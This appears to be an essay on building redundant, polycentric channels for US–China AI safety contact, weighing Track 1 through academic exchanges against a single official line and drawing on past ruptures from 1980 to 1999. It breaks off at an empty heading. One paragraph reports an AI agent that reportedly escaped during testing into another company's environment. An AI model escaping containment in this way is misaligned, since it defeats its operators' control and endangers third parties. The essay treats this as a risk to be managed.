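# Redundant and polycentric channels for AI safety contact between rival states

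## Kinds of contact between rival states, and what AI safety contact is for

AI safety contact between rival states means the meetings, messages and technical exchanges that people in competing countries use to deal with dangers from advanced AI that threaten both sides. Serving officials conduct some of it, and former officials, companies, testing bodies and university scientists conduct the rest. A channel is a standing arrangement for such contact, with named people on each side who can exchange messages or meet. A set of channels is redundant if contact would continue after the loss of any one of them. It is polycentric if several bodies run the channels somewhat independently while taking account of one another.

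The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, show why the design of such channels matters. Their governments held one formal meeting on AI in May 2024. The next was on 20 September 2026, when the teams of Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Experts from the two countries kept meeting during those twenty-eight months. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counted twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West, a figure cited by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel. The participants in those dialogues could not make commitments or answer calls on behalf of a government.

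### Five levels of contact

The term "tracks" dates to 1981, when the US diplomat Joseph Montville coined "Track Two" for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations.

Track 1 is contact between serving officials who act for their governments. The New York talks of September 2026 are an example.

In Track 1.5 meetings, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. In June 2013, for example, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) took a delegation to Beijing that included a former national security adviser, a former chief of naval operations, and a group of Pentagon and State Department officials. Some writers also use the term when private participants come with something close to instructions from their government.

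Track 2 is dialogue between experts, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments, such as the seven-year series on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Lab-to-lab contact is direct exchange between the two sides' AI developers or technical testing bodies. An example would be a meeting where the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the Commerce Department, compared test procedures with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions.

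Academic contact is routine scientific exchange through joint papers, visits, and conferences. For example, an American and a Chinese research group might compare ways of measuring whether a model deceives its users. Academic contact begins to overlap with Track 2 when the scientists draft joint recommendations, as they do in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

### Why rivals want it

Governments with very different political systems worry about a similar short list of AI dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. For contact between two rivals, these dangers fall into three kinds.

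Misuse by non-state actors is the easiest to discuss, because neither government gains from it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan gives the examples of terrorists using AI to paralyse a power grid, design a pathogen that evades detection, or send lethal drones with little notice. Attackers anywhere can use a model that a company in one country releases openly, so each side has a stake in the other's safeguards.

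Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it. Anyone can download an open model, so American and Chinese engineers did not have to talk to each other. If the agent had reached servers in China, the two sides would have needed to talk, because the Americans would have known what the system was and how to stop it, while the Chinese would have held the records of what it was doing.

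The remaining danger is that one side mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Suppose an AI agent run by a company in one country breaks into an electricity network in the other. The network's engineers see an intrusion from a rival's territory. Their government has hours, perhaps less, to decide what it means, and the other government may not yet know that anything has happened. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns that under such conditions an accident could trigger retaliation. Such misreadings can also happen without AI. Finkelstein (2023), a China specialist at the US research organisation CNA, recounts that in the autumn of 2020 analysts in the Chinese military convinced themselves that the United States was preparing an attack for domestic political reasons. The two sides opened lines of communication, the Americans gave assurances,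 and the scare passed.

None of this requires trust. R. David Edelman, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua series, describes its basis in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) as mutual interest. Sceptics reply that governments can be interested in talking without being interested in results. Kimmel, who favours talks, grants that both governments may want to talk without acting, whether to fill out a summit communiqué, look responsible or stall binding rules. They may also use the same words for different things. "Secure and controllable" AI can mean AI that protects its users, or AI that protects a state's own technology and security against foreigners. Kimmel proposes leaving export controls to the economic talks, accepting that the two sides will never agree on censorship, and limiting the safety agenda to threats that both countries face.

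Kimmel, a diplomat, also asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China and six people active in unofficial AI dialogues to score twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. These results can't settle the question, because the panel had only thirteen people, whom Kimmel found through his own contacts and their referrals.

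### Four jobs a channel can do

People usually think of a hotline as a channel for **urgent warnings**. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph courier to send its messages home. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping that the courier would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Lawfare uses this story to explain why Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963. The sender of an AI warning would have to say which system is involved, whether it is still running, what it has touched and how to block it. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create an incident channel reserved for such warnings. Two months later, they had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

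**Explaining intentions** means telling the other side what an action is for before it draws its own conclusion. In 1967 the United States used the hotline to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have read as hostile, according to The Watch. Speed helps, but an explanation is worth little unless the other side believes it comes from the people in command.

**Exchanging technical methods** means sharing how each side tests its models before release, classifies risks and investigates failures. This job needs the least trust, because a laboratory that receives a test procedure can run it and see whether it works. It still requires reciprocity. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange on evaluation and on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model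 misbehave). She adds that China would not accept a subordinate place in frameworks that the United States defined alone.

**Preparing agreements** is slow. Sullivan reports that one joint sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the two presidents issued in November 2024, took more than a year to negotiate. Unofficial contact can start the process. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and ended as Track 1, according to USIP's guide to the tracks.

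Official language already covers much of this list. In a speech on 10 November 2026, Bessent gave the new government dialogue the tasks of preventing misunderstanding, exchanging practices for testing models and alerting each side to serious incidents (reported by ChinaTechNews in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose dividing the work of a standing dialogue somewhat differently, into shared definitions, routine information sharing, incident notification and review after an incident. The review stage is a useful addition because a warning sent in the first hour will often be wrong in its details, and if the government that sent it never corrects them, the other side will find its next warning harder to believe.

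### Which level suits which job

The table shows how well each level typically does each job. The entries are judgements, and a particular channel can do better or worse.

| | Track 1 | Track 1.5 | Track 2 | Lab-to-lab | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent warning** | Strong, if someone answers | Weak | Weak; can relay a message | Strong on facts, weak on official meaning | Weak |
| **Explaining intentions** | Strong | Useful, but unofficial | Useful as background | Only for the organisation's own conduct | Weak |
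| **Exchanging technical methods** | Depends on who is sent | Moderate | Good | Strongest | Strong for publishable work |
| **Preparing agreements** | Concludes them | Tries out proposals | Produces ideas and drafts | Supplies workable technical terms | Supplies evidence |
| **Speed** | Minutes to days | Weeks or months | Months | Hours, if contacts exist | Months |
| **Authority** | Highest | None formally; close to those who have it | None | Over its own systems and tests | None |
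| **Expertise** | Often thin | Mixed | High, with time to use it | Highest on current models | High |
| **Deniability** | Low | Fairly high | High | Moderate | High |

The wide range for Track 1 speed reflects how official lines work in practice. According to China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, most Chinese military hotlines require one side to give notice, the other to agree to talk, and the two to fix a time before they speak. The protocol allows 48 hours for a response. The only exception it found was the lines between Chinese and Indian front-line commanders on their disputed border. Authority also varies within Track 1. Dong Jun, China's defence minister at the time, was the natural counterpart of the US defence secretary, but he did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which holds real decision-making power over the armed forces.

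Companies, universities and specialist safety groups know most about advanced models, while governments make policy and manage crises. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". A government can send specialists to an official meeting, but they need specialists from the other side to talk to. In May 2024 the American team consisted of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. A Brookings commentary judged this a mismatch.

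Deniability means that a government can disown what someone said. It lets officials at a Track 1.5 meeting go beyond their talking points and raise an idea to see how the other side reacts. Edelman counts it among the main attractions of Track 2, along with time, because outside experts can spend a hundred hours on one dialogue and serving officials cannot. But the listener cannot tell how much weight a deniable remark carries. USIP's specialists accordingly find that unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some link to formal policy, for example through confidential briefings afterwards. Sullivan wants Track 2 to continue but does not think it can replace talks between governments.

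### Suspension as a penalty

Channels between rivals seldom break down for technical reasons. More often a government makes a political decision to stop using them. Such a suspension is usually a protest or penalty. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation in other fields, including the return of illegal immigrants and legal assistance in criminal cases (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Finkelstein writes that both China and the United States have over the years cut back or broken off military contact to show displeasure.

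Suspending contact appeals to governments because it requires little sacrifice, takes effect at once, shows the public at home that they have responded, and is simple to reverse. It also does the most harm to the side that values the contact more. American commanders have consistently asked for more lines to the Chinese military, so China gains leverage by withholding them. Chinese scholars quoted in China Brief describe refused calls and delayed replies as ways to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment adds that Chinese leaders fear a dependable hotline would embolden the United States to fly more surveillance missions near China, since the line would make any collision easier to manage.

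A government can get much the same effect without an announcement, by not answering calls. In August 2022 the direct lines between defence ministers and chiefs of staff remained in place, but the Chinese side did not answer them, according to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reported that when the Pentagon called about a Chinese balloon over the United States in early 2023, China's defence minister declined the call because, his ministry said, Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere". Anyone counting channels therefore has to ask whether people use them under strain, as well as whether they exist.

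AI safety talks can be suspended over a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. Kimmel notes that climate talks were among the talks suspended over the Taiwan visit, although the climate had not been in dispute that week. The renewed AI contact has so far survived friction over AI itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026, days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. The contact has not yet faced a collision at sea or a crisis over Taiwan.

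Most of the evidence on how such channels work comes from the United States and China, and much of it concerns military rather than AI contact. An older case is the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, which their leaders used during the Six-Day War and after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet case is a fair guide to lines between governments but a poor guide to contact between labs. As Sullivan points out, competing private companies drive AI development in the United States, so the talks must involve a wider range of people than nuclear arms control did.

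## Why use several channels: the theory and the case for a single one

Political scientists and engineers have separately worked out reasons for spreading one function over several bodies. Scholars of polycentric governance study whether many independent decision-makers can produce order without anyone in charge. Redundancy theorists study whether spare parts make a system more reliable, and a few have asked the same question about organisations. Both groups were arguing against the ideal of a single organisation without overlap or waste. That ideal also has good arguments in its favour, and some of them are especially strong for contact between rival states.

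### Polycentric governance

In the 1950s, American metropolitan areas had many governments of different sizes working side by side. Critics saw "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) doubted that merging them was the solution. They called the existing arrangement polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. They argued that such an arrangement could still work as a coherent system if the centres took one another into account by competing, making contracts and cooperating, or bringing their disputes to a central body.

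Researchers at Indiana University later tested the idea on policing. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls that they never found a large department that provided direct services to citizens better than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, they also found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. An arrangement can therefore be polycentric without being redundant, and AI safety contact could easily end up that way because each level suits different jobs. If only company engineers can explain what a runaway model is doing, then without lab-to-lab contact the other side can't get that explanation, even if the other four levels keep meeting.

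In a 2010 article on climate change, Ostrom argued that cities, firms and regions should act before a treaty arrives and learn from one another's experiments. She thought that doing nothing until then was the riskiest course. Under the usual theory of collective action, nobody makes sacrifices for the common good unless an outside authority sets rules and punishes those who break them. World politics has no such authority, so on this theory everyone waits for an enforceable treaty. Ostrom pointed to field studies and laboratory experiments in which a surprising number of small and medium-sized groups cooperated without outside enforcement. Their members could earn a reputation for keeping their word, and they believed that most others were complying.

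This suits rivals who cannot agree on a treaty, but only up to a point, because contacts do not add up the way emission cuts do. Small cuts by a thousand cities together make a measurable difference, but ten workshops among scientists do not amount to one official warning. Her account of trust applies better to these contacts. People who have dealt with each other repeatedly on small matters have some basis for deciding whether to believe a message about a large one.

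### Do contacts between rivals meet the conditions?

Polycentric arrangements can also work badly. Carlisle's *Governing Complexity* (2018) presents a model, developed with Rebecca Gruby, of what such an arrangement needs to work well. Two features define the arrangement, and seven more help it deliver the advantages its supporters expect, which are adapting to change, fitting rules to the problem, and limiting the damage when something fails. The model draws on research into fisheries, river basins and other shared natural resources, and Carlisle doesn't claim that it applies elsewhere. The table below extends it to rival states, and the right-hand column is a judgement about contact between the United States and China in late 2026.

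| Feature | What it supports in Carlisle's model | US–China AI contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Several overlapping centres with some autonomy** (defining) | Adapting, fit, limiting failure | Partly; either government can keep its own people away |
| Centres use different rules and methods | Adapting, fit, limiting failure | Yes; officials, companies and scientists work differently |
| Centres exist at different levels and across jurisdictions | Fit, limiting failure | Different levels, but no body with authority in both countries |
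| Authority covers the whole extent of the problem | Fit | No; each government controls only its own developers |
| **Centres take account of one another** (defining) | Adapting, fit | Partly; it depends on briefings between unofficial and official participants |
| General rules apply to everyone | Adapting | Hardly; there are a few joint statements |
| Centres have forums for deliberation and learning | Adapting, fit | Yes, mostly unofficial ones |
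| Someone can hold decision-makers to account | Adapting | Only within each country |
| Centres have several ways to settle conflicts | Adapting | Negotiation only |

Carlisle links only three of the nine features to limiting failure: semi-independent centres, different methods, and different levels. Rivals can have all three without sharing a legislature or a court. The features they most clearly lack, such as general rules and ways to settle conflicts, mainly support adaptation. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes decision-makers in the systems Elinor Ostrom studied as coordinating "within a shared overarching system of rules". Washington and Beijing have little beyond reciprocity, since each can withhold what the other withholds. Several channels between them may therefore preserve some contact, but there is less reason to expect the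 set to correct its own faults.

Carlisle, following the commons scholar Graham Marshall, holds that autonomy in practice matters more than autonomy on paper, because a central government can control a nominally separate body through money and reporting duties. No authority stands above Washington and Beijing, but each has power over the people on its own side. A Chinese university, a Chinese testing network and a Chinese ministry look like three centres, yet a single instruction could keep all of them away from a meeting. American companies and universities are freer to ignore their government's wishes, but Washington can still refuse a visa or forbid a technical exchange under export rules.

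Elinor Ostrom's best-known illustration of redundancy depends on independence. She imagined a coast where every new fishing policy has a one-in-ten chance of failing. Three independent authorities would all fail only one time in a thousand. If they take orders from the same ministry, the chance that all three fail moves back towards one in ten.

Carlisle also describes a real fishery with a different kind of protection. Lobster fishers in Maine control who may fish and make some of the informal day-to-day rules, while state law protects the breeding stock. When local failures threatened the lobsters, state regulators stepped in. The two levels could back each other up despite having different powers, but the regulators had authority over the fishers. Nobody has such authority over both ends of a channel between rivals, so if one side stops attending, no higher body can step in and do its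 part.

### Why overlap can make an organisation more reliable

The political scientist Martin Landau made the case for overlap in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He opens with an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder. The pilot explained that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft, and that designers build such safety factors into every plane. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is so redundant.

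Many administrators of his day instead wanted an organisation in which every unit did one thing and fitted exactly with the rest. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a blog post on weapons buying, gives the example of the Pentagon budgeting system associated with Robert McNamara, the defence secretary of the 1960s. Officials looked for duplicated projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighter aircraft, and tried to replace them with a single best solution. An organisation without duplicates works only while every unit works. If each unit has a spare, a function stops only when both fail, so the organisation can be reliable even if its parts fail fairly often.

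*DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) also quotes Landau's point that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" has no way to detect its own errors. A government with one line to its rival is in this position. When the Chinese side did not answer the Pentagon's calls in August 2022, leaders may have ordered the silence, or nobody on duty may have had permission to pick up. An American scholar in touch with a retired Chinese officer might have found out which explanation was right.

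*Redundancy as a Strategy in Disaster Response Systems*, a study of three large wildfires, distinguishes backup, cross-functionality, duplication and cross-checking as forms of overlap, each with its own benefits and risks. Between rival states, a backup is a second official line that stays idle until the main one fails. Cross-functionality means that people in one channel can do part of another channel's work, as when participants in a Track 2 dialogue pass on a message. With duplication, a government sends the same warning down two lines, and with cross-checking, the receiver compares reports that arrived by different routes.

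Landau's pilot had no spare rudder, so he relied on cross-functionality, using other parts of the plane to do the rudder's job. Unofficial contact mostly covers for official contact in the same way. This is weaker than a true backup, because a professor who relays a minister's message cannot show that the minister sent it.

### How extra channels can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts and officials called for more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces at length his three mechanisms by which redundancy can backfire: common-cause failure (which he calls common-mode error), shirking, and greater risk-taking.

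#### Common causes

An extra jet engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Boeing's engineers weighed these effects for the 777 and judged two engines safer than three or more. An outside cause can also stop every engine at once. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of volcanic ash that stopped all four engines of an aircraft.

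Channels between states can fail together, either because one political decision closes several of them or because a scandal in one spreads to the others. In August 2022, a single decision by China ended or suspended military, criminal-justice and climate contacts, although different agencies ran them. If police in one country arrest a visiting scientist as a spy, politicians may demand an end to every exchange, including some that had run quietly for years. A new academic programme therefore brings a small chance of losing the other channels, and its designers have to weigh that against the help it would give when those channels are down for other reasons.

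#### Shirking

Redundancy can work differently with people than with spare engines, because people know they have backups. Sagan argued that guards may become less reliable because they expect colleagues to make up for their lapses. After an AI incident, a company might assume that its government has warned the other side, while officials assume that the engineers have already done so. Both would be strongly tempted to leave the warning to someone else, since whoever sends it has to admit to a failure.

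Lieberman's 2011 study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, cited by Carlisle, provides evidence for this from public administration. Several bodies were responsible for the same or similar tasks, so each could neglect the work and rely on the others, and citizens could not tell whom to blame. Sovacool, also cited by Carlisle, argues that many centres can improve accountability, because special interests find it harder to capture several levels of government than one. That protects citizens against corruption but does little for a foreign government waiting for a call.

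#### Greater risk-taking

Sagan's main illustration is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two O-rings, the second meant to seal the joint if hot gas burned through the first. The night before the launch, senior managers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, favoured a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had made both rings less resilient. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to people following established rules on acceptable risk, so the case supports Sagan's argument but doesn't prove it.

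Tong Zhao describes the same mechanism in his account of why Chinese leaders distrust hotlines. They think a dependable line would embolden American pilots. AI developers might likewise release an agent sooner if they expect a quick warning to contain any damage abroad. Leaders may also suspend the official channel more readily if they believe that scientists will keep talking unofficially whatever happens, because they would have less to lose. This last possibility is speculative, but a designer can't rule it out.

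#### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a reason for care but had not shown that more guards are worse. Whether they are depends on how strong the effects of adding guards are, which nobody has measured. In one of Sagan's illustrations, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard on the force, and by the sixth the force is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The force then performed far better at its peak, and it later declined but never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness soon reached almost 100% and stayed there over a wide range of force sizes.

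Extra guards can also bring benefits that Sagan left out. A site with enough guards can require two people to be present for any critical act. Similarly, a government with several channels can seek confirmation from a second source before acting on an alarming report. Bunn wanted to settle the matter by using mock attacks to test how guard forces of different sizes perform.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of Sagan's mechanisms and found that common-cause failure made extra guards counterproductive and that shirking made the problem worse. Greater risk-taking alone did not make extra guards counterproductive. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but cannot show how real guards or diplomats behave. Still, it is a reason to look for common causes before worrying about shirking or risk-taking.

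### The case for one authoritative channel

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power grid. Within an hour, a US official telephones Beijing, the company's security team writes to the grid operator, and an American professor passes on what she has heard. The company says it has contained the agent, but the official, working from an earlier briefing, says it is still running. Everyone is honest, but Chinese officials have to spend scarce time deciding whom to believe, and a suspicious official could take the discrepancy for a trick. With a single channel, they might get less information, but they would know that whatever came through it was the American government's position and that they could hold Washington to it.

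A single channel also makes someone responsible. If only one office has the duty to send warnings, it cannot assume that another office has sent one, and legislators know whom to question if a warning never goes out.

A single channel also makes it harder for one government to play the other's representatives against each other. With several channels, Chinese negotiators who dislike a demand from the US Treasury could turn to American companies or academics and quote their milder language back to the Treasury. American officials could do the same with Chinese scientists. Elinor Ostrom lists gaming the system and free riding among the problems that critics find in polycentric climate policy, and both have equivalents in AI safety contact. One side can collect the other's test methods in a dozen seminars and share little of its own. Either government can move an unwelcome subject to a forum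 that cannot produce a binding agreement, then cite that forum as proof of its commitment.

Coordination also takes money and attention, and Carlisle notes that it can be expensive in large or dispersed systems. Bunn's evidence on guards suggests a further drawback of rapid growth, since some American nuclear plants that expanded security after 2001 had tired guards and weaker background checks. Few people know frontier models well, understand the other country and have the confidence of their own government. New dialogues would probably draw on the same few people, who would then have less time for each.

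Scholars of international institutions have had a similar debate about rule-making bodies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found that political power and efficiency are advantages of a central body, but that it risks being slow and brittle and may find it difficult to get many states to join while keeping the rules strict. The paper argued that a good central body could be better than fragmentation, but being locked into a bad one could be worse. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) was more favourable to fragmentation. It argued that a regime complex, a loosely connected set of narrower agreements and institutions, has advantages under certain conditions over any comprehensive regime that governments could actually agree on.

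The case for several channels depends partly on whether they are compared with an ideal single channel or a real one. If a single channel were well staffed, trusted and open in every crisis, few designers would want much else. But the single channel that the United States and China had for AI fell idle for more than two years after its first meeting, while unofficial dialogues continued. This record also supports the case for a single channel, because the unofficial dialogues could not replace an official warning line and did not quickly bring the governments back to talks.

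### When each view holds

Much of the disagreement is about whether silence does more harm than a false or unauthorised message. Extra channels make silence less likely, because only one of them has to work, but they also make it more likely that a misleading message gets through. If three independent channels each have a one-in-ten chance of carrying a misleading message in a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single channel. Several channels are better where silence is the main danger, as in the exchange of safety research during a long political freeze, but the case for a single official channel is much stronger where a government might act at once on a wrong message, as in the first hour of a suspected attack.

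The argument for several channels also requires that they can fail independently. Two dialogues with different hosts and funders count as one if the same ministry approves both delegations and would cancel both over the same dispute. The second one adds cost and some risk of confusion, but little protection. The first question about a proposed channel is therefore who could close it and what disputes might lead them to do so.

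Advocates of a single channel have to assume that both governments will keep it open and staff it with people who can understand the subject. If either assumption fails, the clarity of a single channel is worth little. No messages get through once one side stops answering, and an official who has authority but doesn't understand the system involved may pass on an accurate warning too late or in terms that the engineers at the other end can't use.

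A government can speak with one voice over several channels. It can name one office that decides what counts as its official position and give that office two or three ways to reach its counterpart, while scientists and companies keep up their own contacts and make clear that they speak only for themselves. This partly solves Sagan's problem of shirking, because the duty to warn belongs to a named office no matter how many people could give the warning. Failures with a common cause are harder to deal with. The AI discussions of September 2026 took place during trade talks, so an AI warning line that depended on the trade negotiators would need a backup that stays open when those talks stop.

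## What past crises cut off, and what kept working

Whether a backup channel stays open in a crisis depends on what causes channels of its kind to close. The table lists five ruptures, one between the United States and the Soviet Union and four between the United States and China. Americans were the first to cut off contacts in 1980 and 1989, and China was first in 1999 and 2022. In 2023 each side called off some contacts.

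| Trigger | What stopped | What survived | How long | How contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1980:** Soviet government exiles the physicist Andrei Sakharov | Joint seminars, workshops and most new projects of the two science academies | Visits by individual scientists; new arms-control talks | Planned for six months; lasted five years | US academy reopened the programme with Sakharov still in exile |
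| **1989:** Chinese army kills protesters in Beijing | High-level visits, military contact, US academy's exchanges | Embassies, secret envoys, some private programmes | Academy's Beijing office: 14 months; military contact: four to five years | Envoys' talks; later a new US administration |
| **1999:** US aircraft bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | High-level military contact; arms-control, human rights and trade talks | Ambassadors, a provincial trade delegation | Presidents' call: six days; military contact: eight months | US investigation, compensation, defence talks |
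| **2022:** Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Three sets of military talks; five kinds of civilian cooperation | Embassies; defence hotlines, though unanswered | Climate: three months; military: fifteen months | Two meetings between the presidents |
| **2023:** US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defence ministers' call; US secretary of state's visit to Beijing | Contact between diplomats | Visit: four months; ministers' talks: fourteen months | Visits, then a presidential meeting |

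### The American academy's protest of 1980

KGB officers detained Sakharov on his way to work on 22 January 1980, according to *Sakharov in exile, January-April 1980* (1980), a report in the underground human rights journal *A Chronicle of Current Events*. The government confined him to the city of Gorky. Sakharov was a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences, and in February its council suspended joint seminars, workshops and new initiatives with Soviet scientists for six months. The first event affected was a conference on lasers, according to the news report *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*.

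The council still let individual scientists decide by conscience whether to visit, and it exempted a new arms control project from the cuts, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Physics Today (1980) listed scientists' arguments for limited contact. One was that the two sides could restart the exchange quickly if the institutions behind it survived. Another was that a total boycott would punish Soviet scientists who had no part in the exile.

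In May 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control, with sixteen members. The Soviet academy agreed to talk, and after an exploratory meeting in June 1981 the two sides held their first substantive one in January 1982. They had held thirty by 2004. The committee gave weapons scientists a place to discuss technical questions during some of the worst years of the Cold War. Individual scientists were still travelling, and the two governments had embassies and a hotline, so the National Academies exaggerate when they describe the committee as providing communication "when no other channel existed".

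The suspended seminars fared worse. The council extended the six-month suspension until 1985. By then the protest had reduced the council's own influence, and the council had concluded that its links with the Soviet academy were too weak to help any persecuted scientist. It reopened the programme although Sakharov was still in Gorky.

### Tiananmen and the secret envoys

By 6 June 1989, two days after the killings in Beijing, President George H. W. Bush had announced sanctions and his defence secretary had put off visits by China's defence minister and navy commander, according to *Military Exchanges Between China and the U.S* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The president of the National Academy of Sciences just as quickly stopped all exchanges with the Chinese Academy of Sciences by telex. Physics Today's *Far from Beijing, Chinese Students in US Fear for Future of Science*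 reported that this affected about 200 students and scholars and about a dozen annual meetings. A large student exchange organisation put off sending 130 teachers to China. In August, the Chronicle of Higher Education's *China Is Reported About to Postpone All Fulbright Exchanges for a Year* (1989) described Beijing's planned postponement as a protest against the sanctions and against American shelter for dissidents.

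Bush tried to telephone China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, but could not get through. He then secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, to Beijing. Deng received them on 2 July, blamed the United States for the protests and told them it was up to Washington to repair relations. The meeting went poorly, but the channel was open. When the envoys returned in December, Chinese leaders discussed practical steps, including the fate of Fang Lizhi, a dissident astrophysicist who had taken refuge in the US embassy.

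Bush had publicly cut off high-level exchanges, so the trips embarrassed him when they were revealed. In *White House Reveals Secret Mission to Beijing in July*, the Los Angeles Times expected the disclosure to add to the heavy criticism of the December visit. Bush's aides argued that the December visit was a "contact", not an "exchange", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Assailed by Democrats on China Initiative*. Historians and former officials still disagree about his approach. In ChinaFile's *The Other Tiananmen Papers* (2019), some praise him for maintaining communication despite repeated rebuffs, and others suspect that his eagerness gave China leverage.

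Scholarly contact recovered years before military contact did. The academy's Beijing office reopened after fourteen months. Andrews (1990), in *People*, called it the primary channel between American and Chinese scholars. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American body, continued its programmes throughout. High-level military visits resumed only in 1994, after the Clinton administration decided to re-engage with Beijing.

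### The Belgrade bombing

On 8 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty embassy staff. President Clinton called it a tragic mistake the same day and wrote to President Jiang Zemin the next. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) that on 10 May China postponed high-level military contact and arms control talks, and suspended the human rights dialogue. China also paused talks on joining the World Trade Organization.

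The United States urgently needed to explain its intentions, but Jiang did not speak to Clinton by telephone until 14 May, after what American testimony to Congress called an "inexplicable delay" (USC U.S.-China Institute, *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing*, 1999). China's state media held back the American apologies for several days. Protesters had meanwhile trapped the US ambassador inside his embassy (RFE/RL, 1999), but the Chinese foreign minister still delivered China's demands through him.

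In June an American envoy brought the findings of an investigation to Beijing. An intelligence officer had used an unsuitable method to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases still placed the embassy at its old address, and reviewers had missed the error. The Chinese side rejected the explanation point by point. Having a working channel let the Americans deliver their account, but it did not make the account credible. An AI developer explaining that its agent broke into a foreign network by accident would have the same trouble being believed, especially if it could not show its records.

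Business contact survived in a reduced form. Less than two weeks after the bombing, a 150-person trade delegation from Jiangsu province visited the United States, but the governor and his deputy stayed at home, according to a Reuters report carried by the Nautilus Institute (1999). Trade negotiators reached terms by the end of the year. The Pentagon was still struggling to restore ties with the Chinese military, and one of its officials described a "lukewarm" reception in Beijing, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US struggles to build military ties to China*. The United States had by then agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for the damaged property. In late January 2000, defence officials from both countries agreed on a programme to resume military contact, according to the US military news service DVIDS.

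### Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon in 2023

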